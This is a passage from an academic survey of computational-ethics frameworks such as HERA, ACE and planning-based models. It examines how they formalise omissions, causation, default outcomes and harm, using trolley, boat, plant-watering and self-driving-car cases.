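*ACE modular framework for computational ethics* (2021), by Gauvain Bourgne, Camilo Sarmiento and Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, continued this line of work with a framework that handles several actions, simultaneous events and omissions. ACE stands for "action, causality, ethics". The framework keeps the description of how events unfold separate from the ethical principles used to judge them.

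In *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics*, Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues (2022) give ACE a new definition of causation. They object to the but-for test, which they note HERA uses, because it fails when two factors are each enough on their own to cause the harm. They replace it with the legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test. A condition passes if it was a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that together were sufficient for the result.

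Absences can belong to such a set, since the definition works with negated facts as well as positive ones. But Sarmiento and colleagues trace each fact, positive or negative, back to the event that last made it true, and they count only effects that change something. In their example, a person presses a switch to turn on a light that is already on, and the program records the action but assigns it no effect.

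This rule stops omissions from being causes, which the 2018 model allowed. Someone who omits to turn off a light leaves it on, as it already was. If a modeller copied Berreby's omissions into this system, they would occur but cause nothing.

In the trolley case, the trolley is on the main track from the start, so the definition traces the five deaths to a placeholder event that stands for everything before the story began. A bystander who does nothing isn't part of the causal chain. If he throws the switch, he causes the one person's death, because he changes the trolley's course, but he doesn't cause the five to survive, because they were already alive. In HERA, too, refraining causes no deaths, but throwing the switch does cause the five to survive.

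Sarmiento and colleagues write that if an agent could have prevented a harm, the fact that he didn't matters for the ethical evaluation, but they leave a "prevent" relation to future work. They also plan to add "enables", as when a person forgets to close a door and so enables a burglary. They suggest defining it by tracing the preconditions of the burglar's act instead of the conditions that trigger an event. But forgetting to close a door is an omission, so if the door was already open, this definition would lead back to whoever opened it, or to the placeholder for the past, and not to the person who forgot.

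Sarmiento and colleagues have a point about encodings, however. Some programs write the deaths directly into the options, so that pulling the lever kills one and "doing nothing" kills five. The swapped equation c2 := a2 is a shortcut of this kind. Sarmiento and colleagues say this makes pulling the lever look rather like shooting someone, purely because of how the modeller formalised it. They would have the acts affect only the trolley's movement and let the program work out who dies. But describing the trolley's movement isn't enough, because the two event-based models can start from the same description and still give different answers about whether the bystander causes anything.

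### Omissions as causes by definition

The syntax of Olson's logic of Kant's universal law allows omissions as well as acts to be causes. A causal law has the form Causes(Does(a, b), φ) or Causes(¬Does(a, b), φ). Olson acknowledges that philosophers still debate whether omissions are causes. He includes them because failing to help a drowning child clearly matters morally, and he thinks that accepting such examples requires accepting that omissions are causes.

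That inference is questionable. On Foot's account, a person who lets a child drown violates a duty to bring aid if he could have helped and ought to have done so, whether or not his failure was a cause of the death.

The grammar allows omissions to be causes but doesn't determine which ones are. Olson supplies causal laws as background knowledge, and his main rule about them, R1, draws a conclusion from a law that is already there:

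Causes(¬Does(a, b), φ) ⊢ ¬Does(a, b) → φ

Under R1, if Kim's not helping Lee causes Lee's death, then if Kim doesn't help, Lee dies. The conditional "if Kim doesn't help, Lee dies" is the ordinary "if … then" of logic, which is true whenever its second part is true. Once Lee is dead, the same conditional is true of everybody, including people who had never heard of Lee. R1 can therefore rule out Kim's omission as a cause if Lee survives without Kim's help, but if Lee dies, it can't rule out anyone's omission.

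Olson's other way of establishing causation, from a maxim's behaviour to its purpose, makes Jones, in Rachels's example, a cause of his own inheritance. It does not apply to people who stand by without a purpose.

### Too many causes

Sarah McGrath, in *Causation by Omission* (2005), discusses a man called Barry who promises to water Alice's plant and doesn't, and the plant dies. Most people would say that his failure caused its death. The trouble comes from the most natural explanation of why:

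1. If a harm would not have occurred had someone performed a certain act, then the omission of that act is a cause of the harm.
2. The plant would have lived if Barry had watered it.
3. The plant would also have lived if a neighbour had watered it, or a passing stranger.
4. So Barry, the neighbour and the stranger all caused its death by omission.

Almost nobody wants to say this about the stranger. Premises 2 and 3 seem plainly true, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to give up or restrict premise 1. McGrath presents the dilemma that either there is no causation by omission or there is far more of it than we ordinarily think.

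HERA's notation reproduces both sides of the dilemma. Let b, n and s stand for watering by Barry, the neighbour and the stranger, and write the plant's death as d := ¬b ∧ ¬n ∧ ¬s. When nobody waters the plant, setting any one of these variables to true saves it, so all three omissions count as causes under the but-for test. If each person instead has a silent refrain variable, none of those variables passes the test, so neither encoding picks out Barry alone.

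Berreby's model does a little better, because its ability condition excludes people who were in another city, though not the neighbour. Its cruciality check doesn't exclude the neighbour either. Berreby and colleagues introduce the check by contrasting a case in which only a man's doctor could have noticed his drug use and stopped it early with one in which any of his relatives could have, but their formal definition doesn't separate the two cases when applied to omissions. If Barry had watered the plant, it would have lived whatever the others did, so his omission is crucial to its death, and so are the neighbour's and the stranger's. The definition does work as intended for the act of watering, which is not crucial to the plant's survival when somebody else could have done it. Elicited necessity leaves only whoever had the last chance to water the plant, who needn't be Barry.

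Helen Beebee, in *Causing and Nothingness* (2004), denies that omissions are ever causes, although she allows that they can help to explain why something happened. David Lewis accepted the many causes that result from counting omissions, and thought that most of them were just not worth mentioning. Beebee's view suits a scenario model in which refraining causes nothing, but the model would then need a separate record of the harms each agent could have prevented, so that theories that condemn failures to help can be applied. A modeller who follows Lewis has to list every potential helper and use the theory modules to determine which of them matter.

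### Adding what is normal

A more popular reply adds a condition about what is normal. McGrath herself defends a version on which an omission causes a harm only if preventing that harm would have been normal for that person. Joseph Halpern and Christopher Hitchcock build the idea into structural equations in *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2015). They rank possible states of affairs by how normal they are, and a but-for comparison supports a causal claim only if the alternative it relies on is at least as normal as what actually happened.

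Suppose it is normal for Barry to water the plant, because he promised to, and normal for the neighbour and the stranger not to. Barry's failure to water it is then the only departure from normality in what actually happened. If he had watered the plant, there would have been no departures, so his omission counts as a cause. If the stranger had watered it while Barry still failed to, there would have been two. That alternative is less normal than what happened, so the stranger's omission does not count as a cause, and neither does the neighbour's, for the same reason.

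A scenario model would have to store this ranking, or at least a default value for each act, and HERA's six parts have no place for either. With this information, a model could distinguish a signalman paid to work the switch from a passer-by who happens to stand next to it, even though the equations for the two men are the same.

Deciding where the defaults come from is difficult. Halpern and Hitchcock count both what usually happens and what ought to happen as normal. If the defaults record only what usually happens, a man who breaks most of his promises no longer counts as a cause of the plants' deaths, because his failures are normal. If they record what people ought to do, the modeller has put a moral judgment into the part of the program that the theories are supposed to share. The input to a consequentialist module would then include causal facts that already depend on promises and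 duties, and the input to a Kantian module meant to work out whether Barry had a duty would already contain the answer.

Sarmiento and colleagues want to avoid this, and follow Wright in holding that causal inquiry should be purely factual. In Wright's account of legal responsibility, a court first identifies conduct that might be wrongful and then asks whether it contributed to the injury. In the plant case, nobody would ask whether the stranger caused the plant's death, because he did nothing that could be wrong. A multi-theory reasoner could work in the same way, with each theory module selecting which omissions to test. The scenario model would then need no ranking, only a list of what each agent could have done and what would have followed. It would still need a causal test that omissions can pass, and they can't pass the one that Sarmiento and colleagues define.

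### Splitting causation in two

Ned Hall, in *Two Concepts of Causation* (2004), argues that the word "cause" covers two relations. One is *dependence*, in which one event would not have happened without another. The other is *production*, in which one event brings about another through a connected chain of events. The two relations usually occur together. When the bystander throws the switch, the one person's death depends on his act, and a chain of events leads from his hand to the collision.

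An outcome can depend on an omission that doesn't produce it. The five deaths depend on the bystander's not throwing the switch, but the moving trolley produces them. The plant's death likewise depends on the stranger's failure to water it. On Hall's view this is less of a problem than it seemed, because nobody is claiming that the stranger produced the death. Rescue has the same structure, since the survival of the five depends on the bystander's throwing the switch, but throwing it doesn't produce their survival.

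To use this distinction, a scenario model would have to store and label both relations, and each theory module would have to specify which one counts as causing. HERA's equations can't identify production because they only specify which values go together. The equation c1 := a1 would be the same whether the act produced the death or merely removed something that had been keeping the person alive. Negation signs can't show the difference either, since a modeller can always remove one by renaming a variable.

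An event-based model is a better starting point because it records the intermediate steps. The NESS definition of Sarmiento and colleagues is close to what Hall calls production, since it follows chains of events that actually changed something, but the two relations differ. If someone knocks away a prop and a roof falls, the NESS definition counts that person as a cause, because they made the prop's absence true and the absence triggered the fall. On Hall's account, the fall depends on the person's action, but gravity produces it.

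In *Causes Need Not Be Physically Connected to Their Effects* (2004), Jonathan Schaffer used this kind of case against theories that require a physical connection between cause and effect. In many guns, pulling the trigger only removes a catch that was holding back a spring, and the released spring fires the gun. On these theories, the gunman would then not produce his victim's death, even though shooting someone is as clear a case of killing as almost any. A modeller who writes "pulling the trigger fires the gun" as a single step will find production, but one who includes the catch will find only dependence. Adding a true detail about the gun would therefore make a killing look like letting die.

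## What would have happened anyway

To decide whether an outcome depended on an act, we have to specify what would have happened without the act. There are at least four ways to do this in a scenario model, and people use the word "default" for all of them.

Suppose a broker manages $100 of shares for Ben. She borrows another $100 to buy more shares and pays $10 for insurance that covers any loss. The market then falls by a fifth. The shares are now worth $160 and the insurer pays $40, so Ben has $90 after the loan is repaid and the cost of the insurance is subtracted. If she had done nothing, he would have had $80. Their contract required her to move his money into a savings account, which would have left him with $102.

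| Default | Meaning | Ben's money | Her effect, by comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction outcome | the result of the inaction option | $80 | +$10 |
| Test state | the result when the but-for test removes one act, here buying the insurance | $60 | +$30 |
| Starting state | how things stood before she acted | $100 | −$10 |
| Owed outcome | what normally happens, or what she ought to have brought about | $102 | −$12 |

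The test state also depends on which act the test removes. If it removes the borrowing and keeps the insurance, Ben has $90 with or without the loan, so the loan looks harmless.

In HERA each option contains a single act, so the inaction outcome and the test state usually agree, but the swapped trolley equation c2 := a2 made them differ.

Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni proposed an early rule for planning programs that, as Lindner and colleagues describe it, accepts a harm at the end of a plan if the harm already existed at the start. The rule suits a case where a patient was ill before the program acted, but not the trolley case, where all six people are alive at the start and the five deaths count as new harms even if the bystander does nothing.

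*AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for auditing multi-agent AI systems, relies on the owed outcome. It ties its variables for absences to duties, so an agent's failure to act can count as a cause when the agent had a duty to act.

### Events on a timetable

HERA's equation for the five deaths, c2 := ¬a1, includes only the bystander's act, although the trolley kills the five people. The planning models of Lindner and colleagues also include the trolley's movement. They separate the agent's own actions from *exogenous* actions, which happen by themselves at fixed time points if their preconditions hold.

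The trolley model has one exogenous action, "advance", at time points 1 and 2. What it does depends on the state it finds:

- if the tram is at the start, it moves onto the track that the lever selects;
- if the tram is on the right-hand track, the five men die;
- if the tram is on the left-hand track, the one man dies.

The lever initially points right. Under the empty plan, in which the bystander does nothing, the tram moves onto the right-hand track at time 1 and kills the five at time 2. If he pulls the lever at time 0, the tram goes left at time 1 and kills the one man at time 2. The program computes the five deaths from the timetable, so nobody has to enter them by hand.

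The timetable can also include another person's conduct. If a second bystander would pull the lever whenever the first didn't, the modeller could add this as an exogenous action, and the five would survive even if the first did nothing. But the modeller would then have added a guess about the second bystander's character to what happens anyway, and every theory module would treat it as a fact.

To test a single step of a plan, the program replaces it with the empty action and runs the rest, skipping any later step that has become impossible. Suppose a nurse unlocks a cabinet, takes out a drug and gives it to a patient. If the program removes the unlocking, it skips the other two steps, and the patient doesn't get the drug. A real nurse would probably have asked somebody for another key. So the test state describes an agent who carries on with the old plan regardless, which may be quite different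 from what the agent would really have done.

### The man in the boat

What happens anyway matters most when it is the same harm that the agent brings about. In HERA's boat dilemma, an overloaded boat with four people aboard will sink unless the crew throws the heaviest man into the sea. Let a1 be throwing him and a2 refraining. Lindner and colleagues use three equations:

- c1 := ¬a1 (the boat sinks unless they throw him);
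- c2 := a1 ∨ c1 (he dies if they throw him or if the boat sinks);
- c3 := c1 (the other three die if the boat sinks).

His death counts −1 and his survival +1, while the others' deaths count −3 and their survival +3. The sinking has no value of its own. Throwing him therefore totals −1 + 3 = 2, and refraining totals −1 − 3 = −4, so the utilitarian principle permits only throwing.

Throwing him into the sea is not a but-for cause of his death. When the crew throws him, a1 and c2 are both true. If we set a1 to false, as the but-for test requires, the boat sinks, c1 becomes true and he still dies. Substituting the first equation into the second gives c2 := a1 ∨ ¬a1, which is true whatever anybody does.

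The case also separates the utilitarian principle from the *Pareto principle*, which never adds anything up. One option dominates another when three conditions hold:

1. every good consequence of the other option is also a consequence of this one;
2. this option has a good consequence that the other lacks, or the other has a bad consequence that this one lacks;
3. every bad consequence of this option is also a consequence of the other.

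The Pareto principle permits any option that no alternative dominates. In the trolley case it permits both options, since somebody dies under each option who would live under the other. In the boat case, refraining has no good consequences, so the first condition holds trivially. Throwing the man overboard saves the other three, which satisfies the second. Its only bad consequence is the man's death, and he dies under refraining too, which satisfies the third. Throwing therefore dominates refraining, so the principle forbids refraining.

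All of this depends on c2 being one variable. Suppose a modeller replaces it with two, t := a1 ("he dies by being thrown") and d := c1 ("he dies by drowning with the boat"), each worth −1 if true and +1 if false. Exactly one is true under either option, so he still dies whichever is chosen. Throwing now totals −1 + 1 + 3 = 3, and refraining totals 1 − 1 − 3 = −3. Both totals have risen by 1, so the utilitarian verdict is unchanged.

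The other results change. If the test sets a1 to false, t becomes false, so throwing is now a but-for cause of something bad, which is enough for a do-no-harm principle to forbid it. Refraining has also gained a good consequence, because he does not die by being thrown. Throwing lacks that consequence, fails the first condition and no longer dominates. Refraining doesn't dominate throwing either, as it costs three more lives, so the Pareto principle now permits both. (Giving ¬t and ¬d no value wouldn't bring back the old verdict. The third condition would then fail, because t is a bad consequence that refraining lacks.)

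Lindner and colleagues say that the model has to show that he dies in both cases. The split model also shows this, so their reason doesn't settle which version to use. There are some reasons to keep one variable. The man loses the same life either way, and "he dies by being thrown" includes the crew's act in the description of the harm. A modeller who splits outcomes this way could also keep splitting them, by the minute or place of death, until every option has some bad consequence that no other option shares and the Pareto principle never forbids anything.

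However, the single variable omits a real loss if the boat would have stayed afloat for another hour. A modeller could add the loss of that hour as a separate consequence of throwing, with a tiny negative value. The Pareto principle would then again permit refraining, because it cannot be used to weigh one man's last hour against three lives.

### When the other cause never gets its chance

The boat is a case of *preemption*, in which one cause brings about a harm and so prevents another from doing so. A year after the HERA paper, Lindner and Bentzen acknowledged that their but-for test "does not cope with cases of preemption". Their example is a man who has been poisoned and is about to die when somebody shoots him. The shot is not a but-for cause of his death, although the disjunction "he was shot or poisoned" is one.

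The planning models have the same problem. Lindner and colleagues describe an abstract case in which an act causes a harm that an exogenous event would have caused anyway. Removing the act leaves the harm in place, so the plan passes their do-no-harm test.

Halpern's broader definition of causation handles such cases by letting the test hold some variables at their actual values. When the crew throws the man, the boat stays afloat, so c1 is false. If c1 is kept false and a1 is set to false, he lives, so throwing him is a cause of his death. The HERA paper mentions this definition in a footnote but calls it irrelevant to the paper's purposes, although it would have made a difference in the boat dilemma a few pages later.

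Changing the test is not the same as splitting the outcome:

| Treatment of his death | Does throwing cause it? | Pareto verdict on refraining |
|---|---|---|
| One variable, but-for test | no | forbidden |
| One variable, boat held afloat | yes | forbidden |
| Two variables, but-for test | yes | permitted |

The Pareto principle depends only on which consequences hold, so a better causal test does not affect it. The split changes the list of consequences, so it affects even modules that don't use causal information.

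### Taking help away

In the boat, the default was a threat that nobody had stopped. The default is harder to identify when somebody has stopped the threat and the protection is then removed. In *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawal of Aid* (1993), Jeff McMahan compared two people who each withdraw help they gave. A boy plugs a crack in a dike with his finger, waits for hours, then gives up and leaves, and the town floods. A worker seals a pipe that is leaking poison, comes back a year later and removes the seal, and people die. McMahan held that the boy lets people die but the worker kills them, because the seal would have gone on working without him.

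The most natural HERA model of both cases uses the equation c := a1, where a1 is taking the protection away. Both agents would then cause the deaths. But a modeller could equally let a1 be holding on and a2 be stopping in the boy's case, and write c := ¬a1. Stopping is then a refrain variable that does not appear in the equation, so the boy does not cause the deaths by stopping.

A planning model can do better. In these models a fact stays as it is until something changes it, so the seal remains in place under the empty plan and nobody dies. For the dike, the modeller can add an exogenous event that takes the finger out at every time point unless the boy holds on again, so the town floods under the empty plan. The outcome of inaction then differs between the cases as McMahan's judgment requires, without the modeller having to label anything as a killing.

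Life support is a harder case. An intruder who switches off a patient's ventilator kills him, but many people would say that a doctor who switches it off at the patient's request lets him die. The ventilator runs by itself, so the patient lives in the inaction outcome, the test state and the starting state. Compared with any of these three, the doctor and the intruder cause the same harm. Only the owed outcome can distinguish the doctor from the intruder, provided that a patient who refuses treatment is no longer owed it.

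People who defend the doctor sometimes say that the illness would have killed the patient anyway. This defense uses yet another default, in which nobody ever connected the machine, and it applies equally to the intruder.

### Harm against a stated default

Some researchers define harm so that the modeller has to state the default openly. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, choose a *default action* and compare how well off a person is with how well off they would have been under it:

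harm = the expected value of max(0, U(default action) − U(actual action))

U is the person's utility. The expectation takes into account what actually happened to them, and the maximum stops one patient's gain from cancelling another's loss.

Their main example is a disease that kills half of the people who get no treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Under both, 80% of patients survive, so a module that used only survival rates could not distinguish them. If the default action is no treatment, treatment 1 does no harm, since anybody who dies after it would have died without it. Treatment 2 kills some patients who would have recovered without treatment, so its expected harm is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

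The default action also determines how much harm the definition assigns to inaction. Suppose a patient gets no treatment and dies. If a passing bystander failed to treat her, Richens and colleagues take no treatment as the default action, and the harm is zero because the actual action is the default. If a doctor ignored guidelines that required treatment 1, they take treatment 1 as the default. That treatment would have saved her with probability 0.6, so the doctor's harm is 0.6. The causal facts are the same in both cases, and the harm differs only because the doctor was obliged to treat her and the bystander was not.

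Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a *default utility* instead, a level of well-being against which the model measures outcomes. In their definition, an event harms a person if two conditions hold:

- H1: the person's actual utility is below the default utility;
- H2: the event, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The event *strictly* harms the person if, in addition, the alternative would not have left them worse off (H3). "Caused" here has Halpern's broader sense, so the test can hold other variables fixed at their actual values.

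This definition can treat a failure to act as harm or as a mere failure to benefit. Suppose Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them, and also decides not to tip a waiter. Both omissions have the same causal structure. Robin had no reason to expect the clubs, so his utility is not below the default. Not tipping harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters normally expect a tip, but not in much of Europe.

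Beckers and colleagues object to default actions with the case of a doctor who prescribes the standard drug, to which the patient has a rare and severe allergic reaction. If the default action is to follow the guidelines, the doctor performed it, so the harm is zero. Richens and colleagues reply that a default action is only a baseline for comparison. To judge whether the drug harmed the patient, one should compare it with no drug, and by that comparison it did. The reply works, but the modeller must know which question the theory module is being used to answer before choosing the default.

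Their own counterexample shows more clearly how the definitions differ. A soldier is drowning, and his officer has a duty to rescue him if he can. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier.

If rescue is the default action, the officer does zero harm, because the soldier would have died in the attempt. On the other definition, the default utility must be higher than the utility of being dead, or the sharpshooter who killed the soldier wouldn't have harmed him. The test can also hold fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter didn't fire. A rescue would then succeed, so the officer harmed the soldier by staying on the bank. H3 also holds, because the soldier would be just as dead after a real rescue attempt, and the harm is even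 strict.

That seems wrong. The officer can't escape it through a lower default, because the default utility describes how the soldier should fare and applies to everyone whose conduct affects him. A default action, by contrast, belongs to a single agent. This is a strong reason to store default actions in a scenario model with several agents, although somebody then has to justify one for each agent.

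Using a default action also creates problems. In the boat case, if refraining is the default, throwing the man overboard counts as doing him no harm, because he dies either way. Richens and colleagues can avoid this by measuring harm along chosen causal paths only, ignoring the act's effect on whether the boat sinks. But they also give two stories with identical equations that seem to need different treatment. In one, Alice steals $1 from Bob and so stops Eve from stealing $2. In the other, she shoots Bob to spare him death by torture. They count only the direct path for the theft but all the paths for the shooting. Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the modeller too much freedom to tailor the result, since the equations don't determine which paths to count.

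The dispute extends to how harm should be measured. *Quantifying Harm* (2022), the sequel by Beckers and colleagues, compares the actual utility with the default utility or that of the alternative outcome, whichever is lower, and takes the largest such difference. Richens and colleagues point out that treatment 1 does harm by this measure, because some patients who die after it would have survived treatment 2. With their numbers, these patients make up 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.16 of all patients, more than the 0.1 calculated for treatment 2 against no treatment.

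Later researchers have used both kinds of default. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) judges a program that advises an expert against a default in which the expert works alone. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) uses a default utility, described as the expected or "normal" one. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) measures harm against a baseline decision. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) drops the fixed default and compares any two actions, so inaction has no special standing. It counts a person as harmed when the action that is better on average turns out worse for them. In *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, Sarvet and Stensrud (2023) warn that the choice of definition has practical consequences for treatment decisions, and contrast one such notion of harm with others that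 experimental data can identify.

### A car that is already moving

All these defaults are easier to state for a bystander than for a moving car. The trolley runs whether or not the bystander does anything, but a self-driving car holds its course by continually steering and controlling its speed. A modeller can predict the same crash either by treating the car's motion as an exogenous event, so that holding course is the empty action, or by making "steer straight ahead" one of the car's own actions, with the collision as its effect.

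Beckers and colleagues discuss a self-driving car that detects a stationary vehicle ahead. The car would hit it in 8 seconds, but the standard for alerting Bob, the driver, allows him 10 seconds to react. The car steers into the safety fence and injures him. They set Bob's utility at 0 if the car hits the stationary vehicle, 0.5 if it hits the fence and 1 if he is unhurt. In their model, "do not intervene" means driving on into the vehicle.

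Suppose the default utility is 1. Hitting the fence preempts the worse crash, as throwing the man preempted the sinking. If we remove the turn into the fence but still hold fixed that the car doesn't hit the vehicle, Bob is unhurt, so the turn harms him. It doesn't strictly harm him, because without it he would actually have ended up with a utility of 0. Bob objects that he could have steered around the vehicle if the car had alerted him. If he is right and we add "alert Bob" as a third option, the turn strictly harms him.

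With the same numbers, the contrast is clearer for a car that drives on. The table leaves out the alert and also includes results under the definition of Richens and colleagues, with two different default actions.

| The car's conduct | Harm if holding course is the default action | Harm if hitting the fence is the default action | Verdict with a default utility of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds course and hits the vehicle | 0 | 0.5 | strict harm |
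| Turns into the fence | 0 | 0 | harm, but not strict |

If holding course is the default action, a car that drives straight into another vehicle counts as harming nobody in that vehicle, however badly they are hurt. HERA produces a similar result, both here and for Foot's tram driver, if the modeller represents holding course with a silent refrain variable.

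## How consequentialist tests judge inaction

In the published trolley case, HERA's utilitarian principle permits only throwing the switch, and the do-no-harm principle permits only refraining. In their paper on action plans, Lindner and colleagues add an *Asimovian* principle, named after the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov, which forbids both options. None of these principles depends on the agent's intentions or on any value placed on the act itself, so their verdicts differ because they treat the deaths differently.

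### Best total, no caused harm, no avoidable harm

A fact is bad if its utility is negative. For plans, the definitions are:

- *Utilitarian*: no state the agent could have reached has a higher total utility than the plan's final state. In symbols, u(sₙ) ≥ u(s′) for every reachable state s′.
- *Do-no-harm*: every bad fact in the final state would still hold whichever of the plan's actions the agent left out.
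- *Asimovian*: every bad fact in the final state would also hold under every alternative plan.

| Principle | Throw the switch | Refrain |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | permitted (total 4) | forbidden (total −4) |
| Do-no-harm | forbidden: without the throw, the one lives | permitted: there is no action to leave out |
| Asimovian | forbidden: refraining would save the one | forbidden: throwing would save the five |

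Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human or let one come to harm through inaction. Hedlund and Persson (2024) describe the trolley problem as seemingly unsolvable for this law in *The Trolley Problem and Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics*. The law mentions injury and inaction separately, but the formal principle covers both with one clause and contains no causal test. An option passes only if it avoids every harm that any other option avoids.

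No option does that in the trolley case, but one does in HERA's boat dilemma. Throwing the heaviest man overboard passes, because he dies either way and nobody else dies. Refraining fails, because the other three could have lived. (If the modeller split his death into two outcomes, both options would fail.)

The Asimovian verdict on throwing the switch also depends on the paper's loose use of the word "plan", which lets Lindner and colleagues compare throwing the switch with doing nothing. If only sequences that save the five counted as plans, every alternative would also kill the one man, and the principle would permit throwing the switch.

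### Leaving out parts of a plan

The do-no-harm test for plans covers leaving out every possible selection of actions, because leaving out only the whole plan, or only one action at a time, can miss a harm. One example is the plan of McMahan's worker at the poison pipe, ⟨seal, unseal⟩.

| Left out | Does the pipe leak at the end? |
|---|---|
| nothing | yes |
| seal | yes |
| unseal | no |
| both | yes |

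The principle forbids the worker's plan to seal the leaking pipe and then unseal it, because the pipe would stay sealed if he left out only the unsealing. Compared with doing neither step, the plan seems to make nothing worse, since the pipe would leak either way. Lindner and colleagues want the principle to forbid the plan of any agent who removes a harm and then brings it back.

McMahan's boy at the dike gets the opposite verdict. In the planning model from the previous section, his finger comes out of the dike at every time point unless he acts again to hold it in. His plan is to hold on for some hours and then do nothing. The town still floods whichever of those hours he leaves out, so the plan passes. The principle therefore matches McMahan's view that the worker kills and the boy lets die, although it has no rule about withdrawing help.

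Testing combinations also detects harm that an agent causes through two actions when either would have been enough. Suppose a robot gives a patient two doses of a drug, each lethal by itself. The patient still dies if the robot leaves out only one dose, but survives if it leaves out both.

The empty plan always passes because it contains no actions, so leaving actions out cannot remove any harm from its final state. This is true however many people die and however easily the agent could have saved them. Rachels's Jones, who watches his cousin drown, therefore passes. *Moral Planning* (Benninger, 2018) evaluated several approaches to generating plans that satisfy the principle. Such a planner also needs a goal, because if it only had to avoid causing harm, it could always return the empty plan.

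The principles also differ in how hard it is to check inaction. A plan with 20 actions has 1,048,576 possible selections of actions. Lindner and colleagues prove that the do-no-harm check is co-NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. The empty plan needs no such check. The utilitarian and Asimovian checks are PSPACE-complete because they cover everything the agent could have done, and computer scientists believe that PSPACE-complete problems are harder still.

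The proof for the Asimovian principle uses inaction. It takes any planning problem whose goal is not yet met and counts the unmet goal as bad. Doing nothing is then forbidden exactly when some plan would reach the goal. So a program that could always determine whether a robot may do nothing could also determine whether any given planning problem has a solution.

### Whether do-no-harm is consequentialist

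Lindner and Möllney classify do-no-harm as consequentialist because it depends only on whether an act causes bad consequences. They explain that consequentialists deny that acts have value that cannot be reduced to their consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* (2003) gives this classification some support, since it defines consequentialism as the view that normative properties depend only on consequences. If an act's consequences are whatever it causes, the five deaths are not a consequence of refraining in HERA, so a test that ignores them fits this definition literally.

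But the principle also forbids an agent to cause one death even to prevent five. Philosophers call this an agent-centred restriction, a rule against a kind of act that holds even when the act would bring about the best outcome. Such restrictions usually belong to deontology. Woollard argues in *Double effect, doing and allowing, and the relaxed nonconsequentialist* that one cannot even state a nonconsequentialist theory without distinguishing between respecting a value and promoting it. She thinks anyone who wants such a theory should accept the doctrine of doing and allowing or find a replacement for it. Under do-no-harm, the bystander must respect life in this sense rather than promote it by throwing the switch.

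The deontological label is better because the causal test decides the trolley verdict. Without that test, the five deaths would have to count against refraining under the principle.

The label matters when a multi-theory reasoner groups its modules by family. With HERA's labels, such a program would report that consequentialists disagree about whether the bystander may refrain. Moving do-no-harm to the deontological group would change no module's verdict, but the program would then report that consequentialists agree he may not refrain, since the utilitarian and Asimovian modules both forbid it.

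When there is one person on each track, do-no-harm forbids pulling the lever and HERA's deontological principle permits it. A reader who saw only the report's labels would conclude that the two families had swapped their textbook positions.

### When the encoding changes a utilitarian verdict

The utilitarian principle adds up the utilities of the facts that hold under each option and uses no causal information. Changing the equation for the five deaths so that refraining causes them therefore leaves both totals unchanged. The change doesn't affect the Asimovian principle either, because it also uses no causal information.

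The planning version counts only facts that hold in the final state. If a bystander leaves someone in pain for an hour until a passer-by helps, the final state contains no pain, so the test counts no harm from his inaction. To include that hour of pain, the modeller has to keep a record of it in the final state. Lindner and colleagues suggest using special harm facts, which become true when a harm happens and remain true forever.

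Leaving an option out of the model can also change the verdict. Suppose the bystander could shout a warning that gets all six people off the tracks. The warning has a total utility of 6, so the utilitarian principle now forbids throwing the switch, which it permitted before. The Asimovian principle, which permitted nothing before, now permits the warning. Do-no-harm permits both the warning and doing nothing.

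Not every addition has this effect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on doing and allowing, when Thomson changed her mind about the bystander, she added the option that he turn the trolley onto himself. She argued that since few of us would take that option, we are not entitled to turn the trolley onto a stranger. If the bystander's life counts the same as anyone else's, turning the trolley onto either person totals 5, and leaving it alone totals −3. The utilitarian principle therefore still permits killing the stranger. Do-no-harm forbids the bystander to sacrifice himself, because the model does not record that the death would be his own.

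The modeller can also attach a value to killing itself, but in HERA this works only if the value is on a consequence, because the utilitarian sum leaves out the values of acts. Lindner and colleagues encode the care robot's lie in two ways, with a utility of −1 either on the old man's false belief or on the act of lying. The total utility of lying is 4 with the first encoding and 5 with the second.

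A modeller who wants the sum of utilities to include the badness of killing has to add a consequence, "the bystander kills someone", that is true when he throws the switch. If this consequence has a utility of −K, throwing the switch totals 4 − K, while refraining still totals −4. The utilitarian principle then forbids throwing the switch if K is greater than 8. The distinction between doing and allowing is now part of the outcome, and the verdict depends on which options the modeller classifies as killing.

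According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, utilitarians tend to count only what an act causes as part of its outcome, but it is now standard to include everything that would be the case if the agent performed the act. On the broader view, breaking a promise can itself make an outcome worse.

This is still not enough to match common sense. Suppose Abe can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his own. Most people think he should keep his promise. But if every broken promise is equally bad, two are worse than one, and he ought to break it. Some philosophers, including Amartya Sen and Douglas Portmore, reply with *agent-relative* rankings, in which the same outcomes can rank differently for different agents. Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises, so the outcome in which he keeps his and the other two break theirs can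 rank higher for him, even though a bystander would have no reason to prefer it.

A case from Howard-Snyder shows what this would mean in a scenario model. Franz, an SS officer, tortures someone to death. If he had stayed at home, his colleague Hans would have done the same thing in the same way at the same time. Suppose the model treats Hans's conduct as an exogenous event and values the victim's death by torture at −1. The modeller can then add another −1 for the fact that a particular man did it. The table gives the verdict on torturing first and on staying at home second, with P for permitted and F for forbidden.

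| Facts with negative value | Utilitarian | Do-no-harm | Asimovian |
|---|---|---|---|
| The victim's death | P / P | P / P | P / P |
| Also "Franz did it" and "Hans did it" | P / P | F / P | F / F |
| Also "Franz did it" only | F / P | F / P | F / P |

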